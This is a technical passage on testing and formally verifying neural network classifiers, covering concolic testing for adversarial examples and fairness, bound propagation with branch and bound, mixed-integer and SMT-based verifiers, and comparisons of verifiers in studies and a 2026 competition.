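Many networks use smooth activation functions, which contain no branches. *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) adapted PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs, to such networks. PyCT replaces each chosen input with an object that holds an ordinary number and a symbolic expression. Every calculation updates both, and every if-statement adds a constraint.

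For the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, Yu and colleagues wrote a version with four branches: input equal to 0, at least 3, at most −3, and everything else. All four compute the same formula, so the branches don't change the output and only give the solver conditions to negate. In a worked example with a small recurrent network, one input, x, starts at −0.8, and the sum entering a tanh is 1.028 + 0.1x. The solver sets x to −10.28 to make this sum zero. The probability of the predicted class falls from 0.681 to 0.552, but the class does not change, so the search continues. A tester should limit the range of x, because a change from −0.8 to −10.28 may be unrealistic.

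The constraints that PyCT sends to its solver do not include the exponential function, which tanh and softmax use. When a symbolic value reaches this function, PyCT substitutes the number from the current run, so the rest of the calculation is no longer expressed in terms of the input. Yu and colleagues add one last constraint before the substitution, based on e^v lying between 1 + v and 1 + 2v when v is between 0 and 1.

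Transformers add another difficulty because attention makes the constraints nonlinear. Attention scores each part of the input against every other part and converts the scores to weights with a softmax, and each score multiplies two quantities that depend on the input. In the one-layer toy network of Hong and colleagues, with a single unknown v, one branch condition is 6v + 6 > 3v² + 6v + 3. Their tool keeps the comparisons that find the largest score in each row but fixes the softmax exponentials at their current values. For v = 2 the network predicts class 9. Negating another comparison gives 12 > 6v + 6, for which the solver returns v = −3, and the network predicts class 8 for this value.

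The solver therefore works with an approximation of the transformer. Hong and colleagues catch false alarms by running every candidate on the original network, but they cannot find inputs that the solver misses because of the approximation.

The experiments tested five classifiers on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, with one input number free to vary between 0 and 1 and a limit of 900 seconds. The baseline was differential evolution, which combines and improves a population of candidate changes using only the network's outputs. Any change in the predicted class counted as a success, even if the original prediction was wrong.

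| Network | Parameters | Differential evolution, successes out of 100 | Concolic testing, successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer | 395,609 | 4 | 46 |
| Transformer, two layers | 396,769 | 8 | 54 |
| Transformer, eight blocks | 108,262 | 9 | 40 |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 21 | 85 |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 33 | 75 |

The method can thus run on networks with millions of parameters, as long as very few inputs are symbolic. Its lead over this baseline is too large to be chance, but the baseline is weak, since it doesn't use the network's internals and has to find the right pixel as well as the right value. Hong and colleagues picked the pixel with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input or neuron contributes to a prediction. In the two-layer transformer, random values for the same pixel changed the class in only 1% to 5% of 100 tests, which suggests that the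 solver finds values that guessing misses. A better control would be to try all 256 brightness levels for that pixel. This would take only 256 runs per image and would also show how many successes depend on values between those levels, which an ordinary image file cannot store.

Hong and colleagues also used SHAP to decide which pending path to solve first. On the two-layer transformer, with a longer limit of 1,800 seconds, this raised the number of successes from 56 to 60 and cut the median time from 468 to 230 seconds. The ranking combines a neuron's SHAP influence with a penalty for long paths, and the penalty probably accounts for nearly all of the gain. With the penalty alone, the tool succeeded on 60 images, with a median of 239 seconds. With the influence alone, it succeeded on only 40, fewer than when it solved the paths in the order they arrived.

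Symbolic values also get lost in ordinary Python programs, whenever they pass through a library function that the concolic tester cannot follow. *Concolixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) uses a language model to suggest inputs when the solver fails or coverage stops rising. On a set of library functions, this raised average line coverage by 17 percentage points. Line coverage is of little use for a network, so a tester would have to judge the suggested inputs by the network's outputs.

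### Testing for individual fairness

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) tests a version of individual fairness that requires two people who differ only in protected attributes, such as race, age or sex, to get the same decision. Like monotonicity, this property is defined by comparing two runs of a network. The paper's tool, PyFair, joins two copies of the network that share all the unprotected inputs and have separate protected ones. The joined network outputs 1 if the two copies disagree and 0 if they agree.

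With this construction, the property becomes a branch of the program. On every path, an exhaustive search has to check whether the output can be 1. If the solver finds this impossible on all paths, the network is fair. Huang and colleagues state that such a proof requires an exact encoding of the network and the allowed inputs, and a search that finishes every path. They avoid the exponential in the last layer by comparing its input with the decision threshold, which gives the same decision. The allowed inputs also need extra constraints, because without them a solver may return a person with two values for an attribute that can have only one.

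PyFair's joined network has twice as many neurons as the original, so n unstable neurons become up to 2n, and the maximum number of paths rises from 2^n to 4^n. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an earlier method that avoids this growth in paths by running symbolic execution on a decision tree built from explanations of the network's behaviour. The tree only approximates the network, so a tester must check its results on the network itself.

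Huang and colleagues first ran PyCT without the joined network, from up to 1,500 starting inputs on each of 25 classifiers, with one protected attribute at a time. It found unfair pairs in 23. Fairify, a verifier for the same property, found them in 19 with a limit of 1,800 seconds. PyCT had no such limit and used 30 parallel processes, and it needed more than 1,800 seconds in two of the five cases that only it solved. Better evidence for constraint solving comes from six networks on which random sampling had measured 0% unfair inputs. PyCT found an unfair pair in four of them, although one of these four searches took ten hours and made about 147,000 queries that had no solution.

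When two or three attributes could change together, PyFair found unfair pairs in 15 of 17 classifiers by searching the joined network. Finding no pair in the other two does not prove that none exists. For one of them, GC4, PyFair found no unfair pair with age and sex as the protected attributes, but Fairify had reported a pair that differed only in sex, which would also count as unfair for PyFair.

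Retraining can make unfair decisions rarer without eliminating them. In one classifier, 9.33% of sampled inputs got a different decision when the protected attribute changed. Three retrained versions had rates between 1% and 2.61%, but PyFair still found an unfair pair of inputs in each, after four to nearly seven hours. An assessor has to decide whether one such pair is a defect or whether the requirement should limit how often such pairs occur.

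To test whether PyFair could prove fairness, Huang and colleagues set the weights on a protected attribute to zero in five small networks, so that it could not affect the decision. The zeros make it obvious that these networks are fair, but PyFair proved it for only two of the five within the 30-minute limit, one of them with two seconds left. The difficulty lay entirely in the number of paths. A network that is fair for less obvious reasons would probably take longer.

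### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Solvers usually ignore the rounding in the deployed program. When searching for a violation of Q on the path with both neurons on, a solver could return x1 = 0.95000000001 and x2 = 0. The exact output is 1.90000000002, which breaks the property. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the input rounds to the same number as 0.95 and the output to the same number as 1.9, so running the program shows no violation. A tester can avoid such cases by requiring a margin, for example y > 1.91, which forces x1 above 0.955.

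Translating the network can also introduce differences. PyCT needs the network as plain Python loops, and Hong and colleagues did not separately measure whether their version matches the original. Running the original network shows whether it also misclassifies an input found in the translated version, but a proof may rule out violations only in the translation. Huang and colleagues therefore limit their fairness results to the encoded network. A later section describes tools that analyse the network's C code, including its rounding.

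### Questions that suit the method

Symbolic execution works best on narrow questions, such as whether any allowed input can switch on a neuron that fuzzing has never activated. In the first layer, the neuron's sum is a linear function of the inputs, so one query shows whether it can be positive. If it can't, the tester can remove the neuron from the coverage target. In a deeper layer, the answer depends on the on/off pattern of the neurons in earlier layers. A linear program like DeepConcolic's checks only the pattern it started from, so if it has no solution, the neuron may still switch on under another pattern.

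The method also helps when a failure is known and the tester wants the smallest change that causes it. On a fixed path with linear constraints, the solver returns the nearest misclassified input on that path, but a closer one may lie on a neighbouring path. A tester who needs the overall minimum has to solve those paths too, and their number can double with each additional unstable neuron.

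## Proving a property with bounds and branching

A formal verifier avoids much of the work of solving paths one by one by computing bounds that hold for many activation patterns at once. It splits these patterns into smaller groups only where the bounds are too loose to decide the property. The running example, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, is small enough that Property P (y ≤ 2.5) can be proved by hand.

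### A proof of P

Each input lies between −1 and 1, so both sums lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. The limit of 4 is correct but too high to prove P.

It is too high because h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), while adding the two maxima assumes that a single input can reach both. A verifier can avoid this by writing its limits as formulas in x1 and x2. When the sum z that enters a neuron lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line through its end points, (−2, 0) and (2, 2):

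ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1

Using this line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, and the bound drops from 4 to 3, but P is still undecided. The line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the line returns 1 and the ReLU returns 0.

The verifier now splits the problem into two cases, h1 off and h1 on. In the first case h1 is exactly zero, and in the second it is exactly x1 + x2, so the verifier no longer needs a line to bound it.

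| Case | Limit on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all inputs | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | undecided, split on h1 |
| h1 off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | settled |
| h1 on | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3 | undecided, split on h2 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | settled |
| h1 on, h2 off | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | settled |

The three settled cases cover every input in the square, so P holds.

This procedure is called branch and bound. It needed three cases where symbolic execution needed four paths, because the limit for "h1 off" covers both states of h2. The saving can be much larger in bigger networks. If a verifier settles a case after fixing 20 of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network, it has covered every on/off pattern of the other 280, up to 2^280 of them.

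The limits also help find counterexamples. For Property Q (y ≤ 1.9), the first formula, x1 + 2, is largest at x1 = 1. The verifier can run the network on a point there, such as (1, 0), get an output of 2 and report a violation without splitting. If the point had satisfied Q, the verifier would have gone on to split.

### Ways of computing the limits

The first step of the proof used interval propagation, which stores only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron and takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Its weakness is that it doesn't track which quantities depend on the same input. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) show this with a simple example in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, which describes the PyRAT verifier. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval propagation puts x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always zero.

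In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) store each neuron's formula as long as the neuron is certainly on or certainly off. When they reach an unstable neuron, they introduce a new symbol for its output and record the symbol's range. The method therefore helps most when X is small and most neurons are stable.

A zonotope keeps track of shared inputs even through unstable neurons. It writes every value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols ε1, ε2, …, each of which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. In the running example x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2. For sums between −2 and 2, the ReLU lies in the band between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so the zonotope represents each neuron by the middle of this band plus a new symbol for the width:

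h1 = (ε1 + ε2)/2 + 1/2 + ε3/2
h2 = (ε1 − ε2)/2 + 1/2 + ε4/2
y = 1 + ε1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2

The range of y is the centre plus or minus the sum of the multipliers, which is 1 ± 2, or −1 to 3. The upper limit is tighter than the one from the interval method, but the lower limit is looser. PyRAT can combine several such methods. Intersecting the two ranges gives 0 to 3.

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, uses two straight lines per neuron. For a neuron whose sum lies between l < 0 and u > 0, they are

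α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is the z/2 + 1 of the proof. CROWN starts from the output and replaces each neuron by one of its lines, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. To get an upper limit on the output, it uses the upper line where the neuron's weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. The result is a formula a·x + c, whose largest value over an ε-ball around x0 is

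a·x0 + c + ε·Σ|a_i|

Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Their method also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh. Because tanh curves upwards below zero and downwards above it, the upper limit is a line through the end points on a negative range and a tangent on a positive range.

The slope α of the lower line is a free choice. If both neurons of the running example use the same α, then

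y ≥ α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α

so α = 0 gives the best lower limit, zero. For a lower limit on y − 2·x1, the best choice is α = 1, which gives zero, while α = 0 gives −2. The right slope depends on the property. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, choose the slopes by gradient steps on a graphics processor, a method now called α-CROWN. They can stop at any time, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct limit.

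| Method | Range of y in the running example |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 |
| Lines with α = 1 | −2 to 3 |
| Lines with optimised α | 0 to 3 |
| True range | 0 to 2 |

Many earlier verifiers gave the lines to a linear programming solver, which finds the best limit the lines allow but has to treat l and u of every neuron as fixed. In a deep network, better slopes in the early layers narrow the range between l and u in the later ones, which improves the later lines. Xu and colleagues show that their method can therefore find a better limit than the solver, although its gradient steps may not find the best slopes.

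### Splitting on inputs or on neurons

The proof of P split on neurons, but a verifier can also cut the input set into smaller boxes. *Closing the Loop* (2026) treats these as the two families of splits. Three boxes are enough to prove P, with x1 from −1 to 0, from 0 to 0.5, and from 0.5 to 1. The values of l and u differ between boxes, so the upper lines have different slopes, and the limits on y are 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, in that order.

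Input splitting, like the slicing of the ACAS Xu input space, is practical with five inputs but infeasible with 784 pixels. It can also fail to finish when a property holds with no margin. For example, y ≤ 2 is true, but any box around (1, 1), however small, contains inputs that switch h2 on and others that switch it off, so the upper bound on y stays slightly above 2. The three neuron cases in the proof table prove y ≤ 2 without further splitting.

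Splitting on h1 adds a condition on the inputs, x1 + x2 ≥ 0 in one case and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 in the other. CROWN uses the split to replace the ReLU with an exact formula, but then ignores the condition and computes the largest or smallest value over all of X. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with bounds computed this way can fail to decide a property even after splitting every neuron.

In the running example, suppose a verifier computes a lower bound on y for the case where both neurons are on. There y = 2·x1, which has a minimum of −2 over the whole square. The true minimum in this case is 0, because the conditions x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 rule out negative x1. A verifier that ignores these conditions is stuck at −2, since no unstable neuron is left to split. (Intervals give y ≥ 0 directly here, but this seldom works in a deep network.) Xu and colleagues restored completeness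 by calling a linear programming solver, which takes the conditions into account, whenever their method got stuck.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed the need for the solver in *Beta-CROWN*. They give each split condition a multiplier β ≥ 0 and include it in the formula. For the case above, the formula becomes

y − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

Both brackets are at least zero in this case, so subtracting them never raises the value, and the formula's minimum over the whole square is a correct lower limit on y. With β1 = β2 = 0, the limit is −2, as before. With both at 0.5, the formula reduces to x1 and the limit is −1. With both at 1, the terms cancel and the limit is 0. As with α, any allowed β gives a correct limit, and gradient steps find good values.

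The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose X also required x1 ≤ −0.1. The two neurons could then never both be on, because their sums add up to 2·x1, which would be negative. With β1 = β2 = 101, the formula becomes −200·x1, which is at least 20. But intervals show that y never exceeds 4, so the case must be empty and the verifier can drop it. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these limits is sound and complete.

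A graphics processor can also compute such bounds quickly in large batches. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness properties of a small CIFAR-10 classifier, allowing up to one hour per property. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neuron to split.

| Limits from | Splitting rule | Average cases per property | Average time in seconds | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | BaBSR | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% |
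| Optimised α, no split conditions | BaBSR | 119,523 | 695 | 17% |
| Optimised α and β | BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 | 6% |
| Optimised α and β | FSB | 208,018 | 118 | 3% |

The linear programming verifier needed over two seconds per case, while the method in the third row averaged more than 2,000 cases per second. The developers of the earlier tools reported the figures in the first two rows, so different hardware may explain part of the gap, but it could hardly explain a factor of several thousand.

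### Which neuron to split

The choice of which neuron to split affects how long a proof takes but not whether it is correct. If the running example had a third unstable neuron with an output weight of zero, a verifier that split it first would repeat the proof of P on both sides and need six cases instead of three. *Learning to Split* (2025), which trains a splitting rule by reinforcement learning, gives a similar toy example. Splitting one neuron produces a case that immediately contradicts the property, so the verifier can discard it. Splitting the other neuron shows only which input is larger, and the search has to continue on both sides.

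BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the limit and picks the neuron with the highest score. FSB (filtered smart branching) uses such scores to select a few candidates, computes the limits each split would actually produce, and chooses based on those. In the table above, FSB cut the number of cases by more than half and nearly halved the time. On a deeper classifier in the same study, it cut the average number of cases from 205 to 41, but the time only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds.

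*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) identifies FSB as the best current branching rule in α,β-CROWN and pseudo-impact as the best in the verifier Marabou. Pseudo-impact estimates how much fixing a neuron as active or inactive would reduce the total violation of the ReLU constraints. An assessor can usually keep the default rule and try another only if the number of cases keeps growing while the bound barely improves.

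### Mixed-integer programming and cutting planes

A ReLU can also be written exactly, with one extra variable that is either 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode h = ReLU(z) for z between l and u as

h ≥ z
h ≥ 0
h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
h ≤ u·a
a = 0 or a = 1

If a = 1, the first and third lines force h = z. If a = 0, the second and fourth force h = 0. Problems of this kind are called mixed-integer programs, and general-purpose solvers for them have been developed over decades. When such a solver maximises y in the running example, it returns 2, which proves P and refutes Q.

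The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, adding the third and fourth lines gives 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the upper line of the hand proof. The solver's starting bound on y is therefore also 3, and the solver tightens it by fixing one a at a time. So the mixed-integer approach is also branch and bound, with the solver choosing the splits.

The solver's speed depends heavily on the bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with intervals, then use slower linear programs only for neurons that intervals leave unstable. For a classifier of handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, this took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. The average rose to 7.8 seconds when they used linear programs from the start, and to 58 seconds when they computed l and u over all possible images instead of those within ε of the given one. In that last case, the solver had to explore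 about 650 cases per image instead of two.

Mixed-integer solvers also add cutting planes, extra constraints that every real input satisfies but some of the values allowed by the lines do not. In the running example, h1 + h2 equals the largest of the outputs of the four paths: 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. None of these exceeds x1 + 1 in the square, so

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

is a valid cut. It proves y ≤ 2 with no splitting at all. No line for a single neuron can express it, because it limits the two neurons jointly. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver and adds them to bound propagation through further multipliers, so that the rest of the search can stay on the graphics processor. Its method was built for ReLU networks, and its cuts come from a general-purpose solver that knows nothing about the structure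 of neural networks, so better cuts may exist.

### Satisfiability solvers

The earliest of these tools search for a counterexample and prove the property by showing that none exists. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It represents each neuron by two variables, its input sum and its output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the neuron's activation function. It then corrects these mismatches one by one.

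Suppose Reluplex looks for an input with y = 2.6, which would violate P. It might try h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.6. To make h1 right, it sets x1 = x2 = 1, but then the sum entering h2 is 0 instead of 0.6. Lowering x2 to 0.4 repairs h2 but lowers the sum entering h1 to 1.4. When repairs keep undoing each other, Reluplex splits on one of the neurons. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many ReLUs, so it needed far fewer splits than a method that tries both states of every neuron. The method of Tjeng and colleagues was still two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest input change that alters a classification.

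Marabou began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the current version, which adds much more reasoning about the network as a whole. Tools in this family accept any combination of "and", "or" and "not" in the property, because the underlying solvers were made for logical formulas. They are better suited to checking properties with many conditions on a small network than to checking the robustness of a large image classifier.

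*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, which combines this approach with bound propagation. NeuralSAT builds on DPLL(T), the design behind most modern SMT solvers. One part of the program proposes on and off states for neurons, and another uses bounds to check whether those states could allow a counterexample. If they could not, the solver records the reason as a rule and never tries that combination again. In the proof of P, the first settled case gives the rule "h1 must be on". The other two give "if h1 is on, h2 must be off" and "if h1 is on, h2 must be on". These three rules cannot all hold, so no counterexample exists.

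The rules save no work with two neurons, but in a large network, a rule found in one part of the search can eliminate cases in another. If the solver finds that neurons 12 and 40 cannot both be on in a counterexample, every later case with neuron 12 on starts with neuron 40 off. Duong and colleagues also restart the search occasionally and keep the rules, so an unlucky first choice of neuron wastes less work.

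### Incomplete verifiers and the meaning of "unknown"

CROWN on its own is incomplete because it computes one bound and stops. Branch and bound with split conditions, mixed-integer programming and Reluplex are complete because they can keep splitting until they represent every neuron exactly. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that the user can get more answers by allowing more time.

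Wang and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of several verifiers on the same network, using 200 test images of handwritten digits with ε = 0.3. Certified accuracy is the share of images classified correctly and proved locally robust. CROWN alone certified 1.0% of the images, taking 0.1 seconds per image. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier that bounds groups of neurons jointly, certified 44.5% in 136 seconds per image. Branch and bound with α and β, stopped early, certified 70.5% in 21 seconds per image. A gradient attack found no counterexample for 76.5% of the images, so no verifier could have exceeded that figure.

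An "unknown" from CROWN was thus almost uninformative for this network, since most of the images it left open were robust. On a residual network for CIFAR-10, however, CROWN proved 24.1% of the images robust, out of a possible 24.8%, in about a second each. Nobody can tell in advance how close CROWN will come, but running this fast method first, alongside an attack, shows how many images remain undecided.

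An unfinished attempt still proves a weaker limit. If the proof of P had stopped after the first split, the verifier would have answered "unknown" for y ≤ 2.5 but would have proved y ≤ 3. An assessor should ask for the best limit reached as well as the verdict, because a limit close to the required one may justify a longer run or a slightly weaker property.

The cause of the "unknown" determines what to try next:

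| What happened | Likely cause | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The tool stopped within seconds with an error | It does not support a layer or the file format | Use another tool |
| An incomplete verifier finished normally | Loose limits | Run a complete verifier |
| The tool ran out of memory | Too many stored cases | Allow more memory, but expect some timeouts |
| Time ran out and the limit was still improving | Too few cases explored | Allow more time |
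| Time ran out and the limit had stalled | Limits too loose for this input set | Try cuts, another splitting rule or a smaller X |

In none of these situations does "unknown" count as evidence that the property holds, or that it fails.

### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

Developers usually test a new verifier on a few networks, against other verifiers they have chosen themselves. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They collected 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for CIFAR-10, and checked each one's local robustness around 100 images. They ran eight complete verifiers with default settings, as an ordinary user would, and allowed an hour per query. Five ran on a single processor core and three on a graphics processor. The main experiment used a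 perturbation radius of ε = 0.012, about three brightness steps out of 255.

For the plain ReLU networks, 25 per dataset, the numbers of solved instances (proofs plus counterexamples) were as follows.

| Verifier | Hardware | Digits, out of 2,500 | CIFAR-10, out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | processor core | 358 | 307 |
| Marabou | processor core | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | processor core | 871 | 915 |
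| nnenum | processor core | 1,754 | 76 |
| VeriNet | processor core | 1,799 | 841 |
| BaDNB | graphics processor | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| MN-BaB | graphics processor | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| β-CROWN | graphics processor | 2,247 | 1,828 |

β-CROWN did best on digits and BaDNB on CIFAR-10. β-CROWN's lead was less decisive than it looks, because the other two GPU tools together solved nearly everything it did. The ranking changed with smooth activation functions. On tanh networks, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 digit instances and β-CROWN solved 319, but on CIFAR-10 β-CROWN solved 497 and VeriNet solved none.

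Much of this variety arose because some tools could not read the networks. On CIFAR-10, every tool that ran on a CPU failed with errors on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances, mostly because it did not support the network's structure. Neurify solved 915 of the 1,100 it could process. Most of its failures on digits came from images stored in a format it does not accept. BaDNB's poor result on digits also came largely from unsupported structures and other technical errors. König and colleagues ran the CPU tools through a common interface, DNNV, and acknowledge that its version of VeriNet lags behind the original. The results are therefore a better guide to what users will encounter in practice than to which algorithm is stronger.

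The counts of solved instances also combine proofs with counterexamples. Among the digit instances that at least one GPU-based tool solved, the tools proved the property for 2,180 and found counterexamples for 128. On CIFAR-10, they proved it for 102 and found counterexamples for 2,262. Almost all of BaDNB's 2,332 solved CIFAR-10 instances are images for which it found a misclassified neighbour, so an assessor who needs proofs should not choose a tool by that number. When König and colleagues repeated the analysis with proofs only, MN-BaB added little to the other two tools on CIFAR-10.

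Running two verifiers should solve more instances than running one if they have different strengths. König and colleagues compared an hour of one verifier with half an hour each of two. On digits, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 instances, against 1,799 for VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, against 915 for Neurify alone. These gains of 1% and 5% are modest. Larger gains may come from combining tools that fail in different ways. For example, Marabou's special contribution on digits grew steeply as ε increased and the other CPU-based tools ran into difficulty.

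König and colleagues also reanalysed the results of the 2022 verification competition, in which developers may tune their tools to the benchmarks beforehand. β-CROWN dominated the other tools that ran on graphics processors there. König and colleagues attribute the difference to the competition's narrower set of networks, 17 for this type of property. Expert tuning may also have contributed, and most assessors will not have access to it.

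### Choosing a verifier and a time limit

The verifiers have changed since that study, so its ranking is out of date. Its main practical lesson, that users should try several tools on a sample of the real task before committing to one, still holds. The sample should include the actual network, because a tool may reject a layer type that the published benchmarks never use.

The choice of verifier depends on the size of the input, the type of network and the software licence. Input splitting suits networks with only a handful of inputs. For small ReLU networks, few methods outperform a mixed-integer solver with good initial bounds, and Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN switches to one for smaller networks. Larger image classifiers need bound propagation on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN requires the commercial solver Gurobi for some tasks, the CORA and NNV verifiers require MATLAB,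 and PyRAT has a closed-source licence.

A longer time limit usually adds few solved instances. König and colleagues calculated that their graphics processors cost about 47 times as much to rent as their processor cores, so they cut the time limit by that factor, from an hour to about 77 seconds, and repeated the comparison. β-CROWN still solved 2,245 of the digit instances, two fewer than before. In the earlier test by Wang and colleagues, the three properties that timed out after an hour account for about 108 of the average 118 seconds, so the other 97 averaged around ten seconds.

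A sensible plan is therefore to try every property with a time limit of a minute or two, then spend the remaining time on those still unknown, starting with a different tool. The assessor should settle the list of properties before the first run and report every one that stays unknown. Dropping hard properties afterwards, or shrinking ε until they pass, would raise the share of proved properties without making the network safer.

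## How large a network can be verified completely

Complete verifiers may need a very long time because checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this in 2017 by translating 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a network. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a fast method for finding them. A fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them.

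### A logic puzzle as a network

A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false terms with "or". The puzzle is to find values for the variables that make every clause true, or to establish that there are none. An example with three variables and two clauses is

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

To turn this into a network, let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and a clause holds when its three terms add up to at least 1. One neuron per clause measures how far the clause falls short:

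n1 = ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))
n2 = ReLU(1 − ((1 − a) + (1 − b) + c)) = ReLU(a + b − c − 1)
y1 = 1 − n1 − n2

The output y1 reaches 1 only if neither clause falls short. But an input of 0.5 for every variable makes the terms of any clause add up to 1.5, so y1 would reach 1 for every formula. A second output excludes such in-between values. It adds up, over the three inputs,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

which equals x or 1 − x, whichever is smaller. The sum, y2, is zero only when every input is exactly 0 or 1.

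| a, b, c | n1 | n2 | y1 | y2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the first clause fails |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | the second clause fails |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a solution |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | not a true-or-false answer |

The formula has a solution exactly when some allowed input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. A verifier can therefore solve the formula by checking the property that no allowed input does this. If the verdict is "violated", the counterexample is a solution, and if it is "proved", the formula has none. Because the network needs only one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable, a complete verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

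The 2026 competition included 100 networks of this type, built from random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of which had a solution. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools, including α,β-CROWN, settled all 100. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible answers, so these tools cannot have tried them one by one. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, found a solution to all 50 solvable formulas but could not prove that any of the other 50 had none. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed solution, but a proof that none exists has to exclude every candidate.

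NP-completeness therefore rules out a guarantee of fast verification for every network, but it doesn't show how long a particular network will take to verify. An assessor has to estimate that from results on actual networks.

### What the 2026 competition settled

The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each team chose between a machine with 64 processor cores and two machines with a graphics processor. The proposers of each benchmark set the time limits, which normally totalled at most six hours per benchmark.

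A wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct answers earn. On a benchmark of 21 instances with image generators, SobolBox, which samples instead of proving, gave 19 correct answers and two wrong ones and ended with −110 points. The best tool in each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others are scored in proportion to their points. A score of 100 therefore means that no tool did better, even if many instances remain unsolved.

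α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT came third with 1,814. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the 3,373 instances and every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it left open or got wrong, 190 came from five image classification benchmarks.

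Tools have become much better at verifying the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues' first attempts took between seconds and days per instance, and some did not finish. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN finished many of the proofs in about two seconds. Graphics processors explain only part of this progress, because nnenum settled 183 instances without one. The developers have also had years to tune their tools to these 45 networks, so a new network of the same size may take longer.

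### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

People often describe a network's size by its number of parameters, the weights and biases that training adjusts. The competition results show little relation between this number and the difficulty of verification. The table gives the instances that α,β-CROWN settled.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled | Of which proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
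| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 68 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 20 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 8 |
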